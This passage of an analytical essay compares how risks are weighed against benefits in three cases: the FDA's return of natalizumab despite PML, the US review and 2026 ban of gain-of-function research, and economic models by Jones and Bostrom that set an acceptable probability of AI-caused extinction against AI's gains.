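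As a rough estimate from these figures, if 1,000 people took natalizumab alone for two years instead of a placebo, they would have about 1,000 fewer relapses in total, and disability would worsen in about 120 fewer people. About one would develop PML, or about three at the top of the confidence interval. PML usually kills or severely disables, whereas the trials counted disability as worsening if it rose by one point on a ten-point scale and the rise lasted 12 weeks. But someone who considered PML 20 times as bad as such a worsening would accept the drug even at three cases per 1,000, without counting the relapses.

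The comparison overstates the value of natalizumab for patients who could take another drug, because the usual first treatments reduced relapses by about 30% and did not carry this risk of PML. FDA staff therefore asked the committee whether any patients should get natalizumab and, if so, which ones.

### The hearing and the return

Dozens of patients spoke in favour of natalizumab at the two-day hearing. One of them, Heather Smith, told the committee, "I know Tysabri worked for me when all other MS drugs failed" (Reason, *Patients Beg FDA For Access To MS Drug*). *Patient Power*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, argued that patients were the experts on whether the drug's benefits were worth its risks, but conceded that those who testify are not typical. People content with their existing treatment had little reason to travel to Maryland.

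The committee voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back. It also voted 7 to 5 to allow the drug as a first treatment, according to FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market*.

The FDA was more cautious than that narrow majority. On 5 June 2006 it allowed sales to resume, but intended the drug for people who had not done well enough on other treatments or could not tolerate them, and who would take it without other drugs that alter the immune system. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* describes a restricted programme called TOUCH, in which only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle natalizumab and only enrolled patients could receive it. Doctors had to obtain a brain scan before treatment so that they could later tell PML from worsening MS. They also had to check each patient after three months, after six months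 and every six months after that.

### What the benefit evidence changed

The public record fits weighing, where benefits make a risk worth taking, better than spillover, where benefits make the risk look smaller. Researchers estimated the risk at one in 1,000 by examining patients and counting cases, and they published that estimate days before the patients testified. In a later presentation, Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, attributed the committee's vote to the drug's efficacy against relapses and did not mention any lower estimate of the risk.

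FDA officials accepted the risk of PML in patients for whom other drugs had failed because those patients had more to gain. They did not argue that PML was less likely in this group.

All three people with PML had taken other drugs that affect the immune system, but FDA officials did not use this to play down natalizumab's risk. Staff told the committee that the data were insufficient to decide whether the drug was safe on its own, and in June the agency still told the public that nobody knew whether taking it alone would lower the risk.

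Some commentators who sympathised with the patients overstated the danger. Reason and the Washington Examiner both gave the chance of dying as one in 1,000, but that was the chance of infection, and one of the three infected patients had survived. Spillover should have led them to understate the danger, though the error may only be loose wording.

We don't know what the advisers privately believed, because nobody asked them to write down a probability of PML before and after they heard from patients. The seven who supported natalizumab as a first treatment may have given its benefits more weight than the other five, or they may have thought PML less likely. The committee also received the new evidence on disability and the reassuring search for cases together, so it is unclear from the vote how much each contributed. The large reduction in relapses was already known when the company withdrew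 the drug.

### How the estimate moved afterwards

At first the risk of PML seemed to fall. Practical Neurology reported that in 2009 Carmen Bozic, Biogen Idec's head of drug safety, put the risk at about 1.2 per 10,000 patients. But many of those patients had probably not taken the drug for long, and PML becomes more likely after two years of treatment.

The figure then rose. In April 2011 the FDA reported 102 cases among 82,732 patients, or 1.2 per 1,000, according to the medical news site MDedge. In *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, Bloomgren and colleagues reported 212 cases among 99,571 patients by the end of February 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* gives an estimate of 3.96 per 1,000 for mid-2015, with a confidence interval from 3.64 to 4.30.

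That is four times the 2006 estimate and well outside its confidence interval, but patients had also been taking the drug for longer. By 2019 the figure had risen only slightly, to 4.08 per 1,000, and about 202,000 people had taken the drug for an average of 3.8 years. The 2006 estimate equals about 0.7 cases per 1,000 years of treatment, and the 2019 figure about 1.1. Most of the apparent increase therefore came from longer treatment, as Major had warned it might. "One in 1,000" was a fair description of the risk over the first year and a half, but a patient planning to stay on the drug for years could easily have misread it.

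Patients' risks also differed greatly from the average. Bloomgren and colleagues had blood samples taken from 54 people before they developed PML, and all 54 had antibodies to JC virus. Among patients without antibodies, the estimated risk was at most 0.09 per 1,000. It was 11.1 per 1,000 among those who had antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system and had been on natalizumab for 25 to 48 months. In 2006 the FDA had told patients that no one could predict who would get PML. By 2012, doctors could distinguish between patients with the same MS symptoms whose risks differed more than a hundredfold.

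New counts of cases led to each of these revisions. Although the benefits had not changed, a patient who had sensibly accepted a risk of one in 1,000 might now have good reason to refuse a risk of one in 90.

### The FDA's framework today

Congress told the FDA in 2012 to adopt a structured way of comparing benefits and risks. The current version appears in the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Reviewers fill in a form with four rows, separating the evidence and its uncertainties from their conclusions and reasons in each row, and then write an overall conclusion. The FDA did not use this form for natalizumab in 2006, but the evidence from that year fits into it easily.

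| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis of condition | MS affects about 300,000 Americans and often disables them | Serious disease |
| Current treatment options | First treatments reduce relapses by about 30%, and many patients cannot tolerate them | Urgent need for better drugs |
| Benefit | 68% fewer relapses; disability worsens in 17% of patients instead of 29% | Strong effect on relapses, modest effect on disability |
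| Risk and risk management | Three cases of PML, about one in 1,000; risk of longer treatment unknown | Restrict use and monitor every patient |

The overall conclusion would be that the benefits outweigh the risks for patients whom other drugs have failed.

The framework has no formula for combining the rows, so reviewers must explain their judgment in words. It also allows the same person to assess both benefit and risk. A reviewer impressed by the benefit could still underrate the risk, although a written count of cases makes this easier for a colleague to spot.

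Every drug can cause harm, so under American drug law the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. Someone who hears only that the FDA found natalizumab safe cannot tell whether PML is rare or the benefit is large, which is why the separate row for risk is useful. People in the rating experiments may have used "risky" similarly, to mean risky after accounting for benefits.

Benefits also affect how much uncertainty the FDA will tolerate. It may accept weaker evidence about a drug's risks if the disease is serious and patients have few alternatives, as it did with natalizumab in 2004. But it can refuse a drug that some patients would take despite the risks if it expects more harm than good among patients overall and cannot identify those who would benefit most.

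### Numbers for patients

The framework is for reviewers, while patients mostly learn about drugs from doctors, labels and advertisements. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed a one-page "drug facts box" for patients, which shows how often good and bad outcomes occur with and without a drug. They tested it in two randomised trials, published in 2009 as *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*. American adults received real advertisements for two drugs, and the researchers replaced the page of small print with a facts box in some participants' copies.

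One trial showed people either the boxes or the small print for two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other. Of those who saw the boxes, 70% recognised this difference, compared with 8% of those who saw the small print. The box group was also more likely to know that the two drugs had similar side effects (80% against 38%) and to choose the more effective drug when asked which they would take if both were free (68% against 31%).

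The other trial concerned drugs to prevent heart disease. Of the people shown the boxes, 72% correctly stated how much a cholesterol-lowering statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those not shown them. Most people without the boxes overestimated the benefit, and 65% did so by a factor of ten or more.

So listing benefits beside harms does not necessarily make a product look better than it is. In these trials, the numbers mainly lowered people's exaggerated expectations of the drugs. But the trials did not isolate spillover, because no group saw the harms without the benefits. The boxes also let people compare two drugs, which probably helped them choose. The side effects of heartburn drugs are also much easier to think about than a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal infection.

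### Conditions that helped

The natalizumab decision depended on a harm that doctors could count. PML has a recognisable cause and shows up on brain scans, and thousands of people had taken the drug. Even so, doctors mistook one of the first three cases for a tumour, and with only three cases, the highest plausible risk was about 14 times the lowest.

The patients who faced the risk were also the ones who stood to benefit, and under TOUCH they had to discuss both with a doctor before agreeing to treatment. Two patients with the same chance of PML could reasonably make different choices. For other products, the FDA has to consider people who never agreed to the risk, such as those who might misuse someone else's opioid painkillers.

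The decision was also reversible. Biogen Idec stopped sales within weeks of learning about the first cases, and the FDA could later bring the drug back for a smaller group. But the harm to patients who had already developed PML could not be undone, and the estimates became precise only after many such cases. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases worldwide by June 2015.

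## The United States review of gain-of-function research

The conditions that helped with natalizumab would not hold for a pandemic caused by an engineered virus that escaped from a laboratory. Researchers have no agreed case of such a pandemic to count, most victims would have had no say in the research, and nobody could recall the virus.

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other microbe so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. Scientists do it to help predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. The dispute began over H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. Two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus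 MC in Rotterdam, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Supporters hoped to learn which wild viruses might cause the next pandemic, but critics feared that the laboratory work itself would cause one.

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits, and then on how to judge future proposals (NSABB, 2015). Vaccine development and surveillance of wild viruses continued.

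### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, supported the pause and wanted quantitative estimates. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) offered an illustrative calculation. Staff of American high-containment laboratories had four recorded infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would lead to global spread. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

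They then estimated the deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby let the share of infected people who die range from 1% to 60%. They gave the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, although their inputs actually produce about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Multiplied by the probability of a pandemic, this came to an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The 2,000 matches the 17 million, so the "2 million" looks like a slip.)

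Fouchier replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He kept the method of multiplying probabilities but changed almost every input to reflect his own laboratory, where ten people had access. He concluded that an infection there would spread beyond the infected worker less than once in 33 billion years. He called this "negligible" and pointed out that the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

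For a laboratory with ten workers, his estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Seven assumptions produce the gap.

| Fouchier's assumption | His reason | Lowers the estimate by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infections are rarer to begin with | No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | 14 |
| Better safeguards | Airtight cabinets, trained staff, people working in pairs | 10 |
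| Vaccinated staff | Flu vaccine prevents about 65% of infections | 3 |
| Drugs after any exposure | Early treatment prevents about 80% | 5 |
| Infected staff give off less virus | They have had the vaccine and the drug | 100 |
| Quarantine | One contact or none, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well | It is adapted to ferrets | 2 |

The vaccine and drug figures come from studies of patients, but the factor of ten for safeguards is Fouchier's assumption. He acknowledged that nobody had an exact number for how well each safeguard works, and he considered a tenfold improvement conservative.

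In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called that factor of ten arbitrary, though they agreed that the safeguards deserved some credit. They thought the vaccine and drug might make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times, and they saw no data behind the factor of 100 for quarantine. They also objected to the starting rate, because zero infections in 70,000 person-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per 70,000 person-years, and because the people counted had permission to enter a laboratory but may have spent little time there.

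Their most damaging objection concerns accidents that nobody notices. Quarantine and drugs help only if someone knows a worker has been exposed. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can't cut the overall risk by more than a factor of ten, however well it works for the other nine. Staff can also take a virus out of high containment by mistake. In three incidents the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently made public, people moved dangerous material out because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated.

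A single route like this can create far more risk than remains after a long series of safeguards. If the chance of someone mistakenly carrying live virus out of the building and starting an outbreak were only one in a million a year, it would still be more than 30,000 times the total risk that Fouchier calculated for his laboratory. His figure depends on every safeguard working about as well as he assumed, so it is hard to accept as an upper limit on the risk.

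Lipsitch and Inglesby's range could easily be too high for a laboratory like Fouchier's. Accepting his factor of ten for safeguards and a factor of eight for reduced infectiousness lowers their estimate to between one in 800,000 and one in 80,000 per laboratory-year, which is still about half a million times higher than his.

Fouchier also pointed out that nobody had recorded a laboratory infection in a decade of transmission studies. But if ten laboratories had done this work for the whole decade, at an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, there would still be an 82% chance of no infections. He added that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so nature is far more likely than a laboratory to cause the next one. This is consistent with Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate for one laboratory, which is about 30 times lower than the natural rate, but the laboratory's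 risk adds to the natural one.

### If the virus is harmless to people, what is it for?

One of Fouchier's arguments for a lower risk also implies a smaller benefit. He thought that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among humans. But the ferret studies were supposed to help identify wild viruses that could spread among humans, and Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that he couldn't rely on both claims.

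Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a simplified example in which a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people, the rest were weakened, and nobody could tell which were which. The risk estimate should then fall to a quarter of the original. But health officials who used the results to identify threatening wild viruses would pick a harmless one three times out of four. Lipsitch and Inglesby concluded that this uncertainty reduces the risk only modestly but could eliminate the public health benefit, or even reverse it by drawing attention away from worse threats.

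Fouchier answered that animal studies can still teach scientists how viruses spread through the air, just as mouse studies teach them about immunology, provided that someone checks the results before applying them to people. This argument supports the research as basic science, but it gives less support to the claim that officials can already use the results to decide which outbreaks to worry about. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia because of genetic changes first identified in ferret experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that this had happened but doubted that it had improved anyone's decisions, since nobody knew whether the viruses singled out were more dangerous than average.

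The more the altered virus resembles one that could cause a human pandemic, the more researchers might learn from it and the more harm it could do. So evidence about this resemblance should move a careful reader's estimates of risk and benefit in the same direction.

### Fear of the research and doubts about its value

Most people in the dispute who thought the research was riskier also thought it was less beneficial. In a 2015 article quoted in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*, Lipsitch called the work "exceptionally risky" and thought it had little public health benefit. Fouchier thought the risk was negligible and the benefits were substantial. Surveys found the same inverse correlation for everyday activities, and here it appeared among experts who had read the same accident records.

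Fouchier called his assumptions conservative, yet nearly all of them lowered his risk estimate. The affect heuristic would explain this. He had spent years on these experiments and presumably thought well of them, and that good feeling could have made each favourable assumption seem reasonable.

But people may have formed their beliefs about the risk first. Someone who has concluded that an experiment could kill millions has good reason to examine its promised benefits more sceptically than those of a harmless experiment. People who think the danger is negligible are more likely to enter the field, where they will learn more about what the work is good for. In neither case do feelings about the benefits need to have changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

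Self-interest is another possible explanation. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field with European and American public funding and was an inventor on a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued from the start that people with a stake in the outcome shouldn't direct the risk assessment. In their reply, they recalled that Fouchier had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" and suggested that his later denials seemed designed to make the experiments look less risky. If his account of the danger changed while his opinion of the benefits stayed the same, that opinion doesn't explain the change well. He may also have spoken loosely the first time.

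The existence of two opposing camps is also very weak evidence that judgments of risk and benefit are correlated. A virologist who thought the research both very dangerous and very valuable would have had trouble writing a letter for either side, so such people are probably rarer in the published debate than in the profession.

### What Gryphon Scientific measured

Lipsitch and Inglesby had called for an impartial assessment, and the government commissioned one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and paid for a separate ethical analysis, according to NSABB (2016). Gryphon's Rocco Casagrande presented the plan on 5 May 2015, the day the board approved its framework for the assessment. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2015) divided the work into three parts, each with its own methods for collecting and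 analysing data.

In the first part, on accidents, Gryphon would model the probability and consequences of events that could lead to an outbreak. The second part covered theft and deliberate misuse, and the third covered benefits. Summarising the finished eight-month study, Casagrande (2016) called the accident assessment "quantitative", the misuse assessment "semi-quantitative" and the third part a "benefit assessment". Interviews informed all three parts. Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) set out goals for interviews about benefits, as well as questions for laboratory safety officers, hospital staff and public health officials.

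In the quantitative part of the review, Gryphon measured how much riskier it was to work with an altered virus than with the natural one, which is a form of marginal risk. This comparison is easier to defend because errors that affect both viruses equally cancel out. But it does not establish the probability that Lipsitch and Fouchier had argued about, and was not meant to. An alteration that multiplies the risk by ten would raise a risk of one in a million to one in 100,000, and a risk of one in 1,000 to one in 100.

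The choice of natural virus for comparison also matters. In a February 2016 talk on the gaps in the study, Casagrande set aside time to discuss using the 1918 pandemic strain, which killed tens of millions of people. Compared with that strain, almost any altered virus would seem to add little risk.

### Deaths on one side, descriptions on the other

Gryphon did not measure risks and benefits on a common scale. Officials could read how much an alteration increased the risk of an outbreak and how the research might help with vaccines or surveillance, but not how many deaths that help might prevent. Lipsitch and Fouchier had not estimated this either. Both calculated the risk to a power of ten but argued about the benefits in prose. AI companies' reports show a similar imbalance, though they often put numbers on the benefits instead.

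Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued in 2014 that the unforeseen benefits of basic research, the usual defence of gain-of-function work, are a reason to fund science in general but not to favour the dangerous kind. Scientists and funders already rank projects by likely value when they award grants, and money not spent on gain-of-function work goes to other research, which may also have unforeseen benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted reviewers to ask how much more good gain-of-function research would do than the best alternative use of the same money.

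This answer gives reviewers a comparison but no number, though a rough estimate is possible. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. If a natural pandemic kills 17 million people once every 30 years, the average is about 570,000 deaths a year. To break even, one laboratory's research would have to prevent about 0.4% of those deaths beyond what the alternative research would prevent. A supporter could defend that claim. At their highest figure, 1.4 million expected deaths, the research would have to save more people each year than natural pandemics kill. With Fouchier's probability and the same worst-case pandemic, it would have to save one life every 24 years.

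The size of the benefit therefore matters a lot at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but hardly at all at either extreme. A reviewer who couldn't say whether the research might prevent 0.4% of pandemic deaths couldn't decide the cases that should have depended on the benefit.

Putting numbers on only one side also affects which errors people find. NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016) shows that when the board discussed Gryphon's results in January 2016, it asked whether the assessment had over- or understated specific risks or benefits. A critic can redo a calculation and show that it is off by a factor of ten, but it is much harder to show an error of that size in a phrase like "may improve surveillance". Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had less than a month to comment on the thousand-page report, so Klotz's *A Commentary and Analysis of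 Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015) examined only one chapter, the one on accidents.

This can hurt either side. Readers may trust the benefits more because nobody has caught a mistake in them, or they may dismiss them as vague next to a death toll. Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement, as three of the round factors in Fouchier's table do. But describing both sides only in words would only have hidden the disagreement. Because Fouchier wrote his assumptions down, his critics could say exactly which ones they rejected.

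### From case-by-case review to a ban

In May 2016 the board recommended extra review, before funding, for the small subset of gain-of-function studies likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It thought some studies should not go ahead because their benefits didn't justify their risks, but it set no numerical limit. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017. That December the health department adopted a review framework, and NIH ended the pause. For each project, reviewers had to judge qualitatively whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

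The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument, partly because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. The board proposed further changes in 2023, which COLA's *Overseeing Gain of Function Research in the U.S* (2023) describes as an attempt to reduce the risks while advancing crucial research. In May 2024 the government combined its separate rules into one policy, which took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous and called for a new policy.

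Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Neither Lipsitch's estimate nor Fouchier's applies to a disease like that.

In July 2026, the replacement policy (United States Government, 2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined this as work that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition of such research. Purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, mostly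 falls outside the ban.

The introduction refers to research that nobody should do "in any circumstance", which resembles a risk ceiling, but the reason given is that the benefits of such research do not outweigh its risks. A footnote to the definition also tells readers to weigh the benefit of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the possible harm. A reviewer could take this to mean that a sufficiently useful experiment isn't "dangerous". The word would then combine risk and benefit in one verdict, as "safe" does for the FDA.

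When research only might meet the definition, the lead scientist and a committee at the scientist's institution write the full assessment of its risks and benefits, so the people who proposed the work help to estimate its danger. An independent federal body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days. Officials can ask for a review within 30 days if they judge that the benefits exceed the risks and that the work is critical to national security or needed in a declared emergency. Members of the institution's committee and the federal body must not have conflicts of interest, which meets one of Lipsitch and Inglesby's demands. The policy does not require anyone to state a probability.

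Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping some of this work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, CIDRAP reported. This warning restates a benefit of the research as a risk of the ban, and it belongs in the comparison as long as reviewers count that benefit only once.

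The policy set deadlines of mid-October 2026 for creating the federal review body and mid-November for agencies to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees. The 2025 suspension remains until both the guidance and the review system are in place.

The new definitions also exclude outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Research "has the potential" to be dangerous only if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". An experiment with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a pandemic virus might therefore not be reviewed, no matter how many people that virus could kill.

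## Economic models that weigh AI's benefits against extinction

The reviewers of gain-of-function research had no common unit for deaths and scientific benefits. Economists use welfare, a measure that combines how much people consume with how long they live. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used it to work out how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the gains from advanced AI.

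### The highest acceptable probability

Suppose people must choose between never using an advanced AI and adopting it once, with a probability δ that everyone dies immediately. Let W₀ be expected welfare without the AI, and W₁ welfare with it if everyone survives. Being dead counts as zero, so the expected welfare from adopting the AI is (1 − δ) × W₁. Adopting it is better if

(1 − δ) × W₁ > W₀

Dividing both sides by W₁ and rearranging gives the highest acceptable probability of extinction:

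δ* = 1 − W₀ / W₁

The earlier rule, which compares benefits with expected loss, can be solved for the highest probability of extinction people should accept. This limit is 50% if AI would double welfare and about 9% if it would raise welfare by a tenth. Unlike a risk ceiling, the limit rises with the benefits.

To calculate the two welfare figures, Jones assumes that consumption per person grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it. He also has to choose a value for the curvature of utility (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility can never pass a certain level.

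He sets that level using the value American regulators put on preventing a death, about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this is $250,000 a year, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. If γ is 2, a year of life today is worth 6 units of utility, and no amount of consumption could raise that above 7.

Adding up everyone's utility over all future years gives, for γ = 2,

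W = 7/d − 1/(d + g)

where g is the growth rate and d is the rate at which later years lose weight. Here d is 2%, half of it because 1% of people die each year. Without AI, W₀ is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With 10% growth, W₁ is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Even infinite consumption would raise W₁ only to 350 and the limit to 7.1%. Longer lives raise both much more. If AI also halved the death rate, d would fall to 1.5%, W₁ would rise to about 458 and the limit to 29.0%. This is because an extra year of life adds at least 6 units, whereas extra consumption can add at most 1 unit to a year people would have lived anyway.

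| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. But choosing γ is partly a judgement about what makes life good, so someone can reject his choice without misreading any evidence about AI.

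The answer can change abruptly in a simpler version of his model, where the risk recurs every year and people choose how long to run the AI. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6, so the AI is worth running for a while. If γ is 1, people should run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With a 2% annual risk, the ratio is 5, and they should never switch it on. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up".

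### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that advanced AI will arrive anyway and calculates how much people should spend to make it safer. His main example has a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even people who care only about their own lives should then spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years, lowering the risk to 0.67%.

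The amount is large because regulators place a high value on each life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

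Nobody knows how much this spending would reduce the risk, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in the 33% where the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

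A 1% risk is well below the 4.9% limit from the first paper. Together, the two papers suggest that a risk can be small enough to accept and still be worth trillions of dollars to reduce.

### Risky surgery for everyone

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins by counting years of life rather than consumption. He compares building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive would eventually die without superintelligence.

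He takes a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of people who already exist count. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. The formula for the highest acceptable risk then gives 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

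Those figures assume a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. An average person has about a one in 40 chance of dying during each year of waiting. The next table shows the best delay if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

| Risk of extinction if launched today | Best delay |
| --- | --- |
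| 5% | None |
| 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years |

On these assumptions, people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a vastly longer life. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also about two percentage points.

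Bostrom then adds considerations such as a better quality of life after the launch and a preference for earlier benefits. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In many of these versions, the best plan is to build superintelligence quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could make things worse, for example by moving the work to less careful developers, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

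The basic model counts every year of life equally, so a coin flip between doubling your remaining life and dying at once is a fair bet. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take it, and in later versions he gives each extra year less value than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. Doubling your remaining life would still justify about a 40% chance of immediate death.

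### Future generations and consent

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and the person-affecting view gives those lives no weight. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole of ethics, but thinks it is worth working out what each part of a complicated ethics implies.

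Caring about future people doesn't always favour caution, though. Jones counts everyone who will ever live, with less weight on later years. When he gives later years more weight, the limit for infinite consumption (with γ at 2) falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too. This result assumes the gamble is the only way to get longer lives. If a later, safer AI could provide them, most future people would lose nothing from the delay.

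His models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As he points out, many people think extinction is worse than that, so their limits would be lower.

An argument based on future generations can also require too much of people today. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that it implies people should make extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The spending model supports them, because the best amount to spend is already very large, at 15.8% of GDP, before one future generation the size of today's population is included. Including that generation raises it to 29.5%.

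In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, although he cites no survey.

Each patient offered natalizumab could decide whether the benefit was worth the risk, but individuals can't opt out of the extinction risk from AI. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. A gamble can therefore look worthwhile on average across the whole population even though many people would refuse it.

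### Delay as a third option

The limit in the first model can only be used to judge whether adopting AI is better than never adopting it. Jones says that waiting until the risk is lower may be better still, but he leaves this option out of his calculations.

Even with his own numbers, the omission can change which choice is best. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and the risk of extinction is 20%, which is below the 29.0% limit. Adopting the AI now gives an expected welfare of 0.8 × 458, or about 366, compared with 325 for never adopting it. If people instead wait ten years, with ordinary growth and death rates in the meantime, and the risk falls to 10%, expected welfare is about 394. On these assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 17%.

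Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include a pause. According to a correction in August 2025, a coding error had kept the original analysis from finding the best option, and the new code showed that pausing was best in some cases. Calculations like these can go wrong even when nobody has a biased view of the risk.

The benefits may also take longer to arrive than the models assume. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth depends on a chain of tasks, and that the ones AI can't yet do will hold back the large gains. Someone who wants to cause harm may need to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. If serious dangers come years before most of the benefits, people give up less by waiting.

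### When nobody knows the probability

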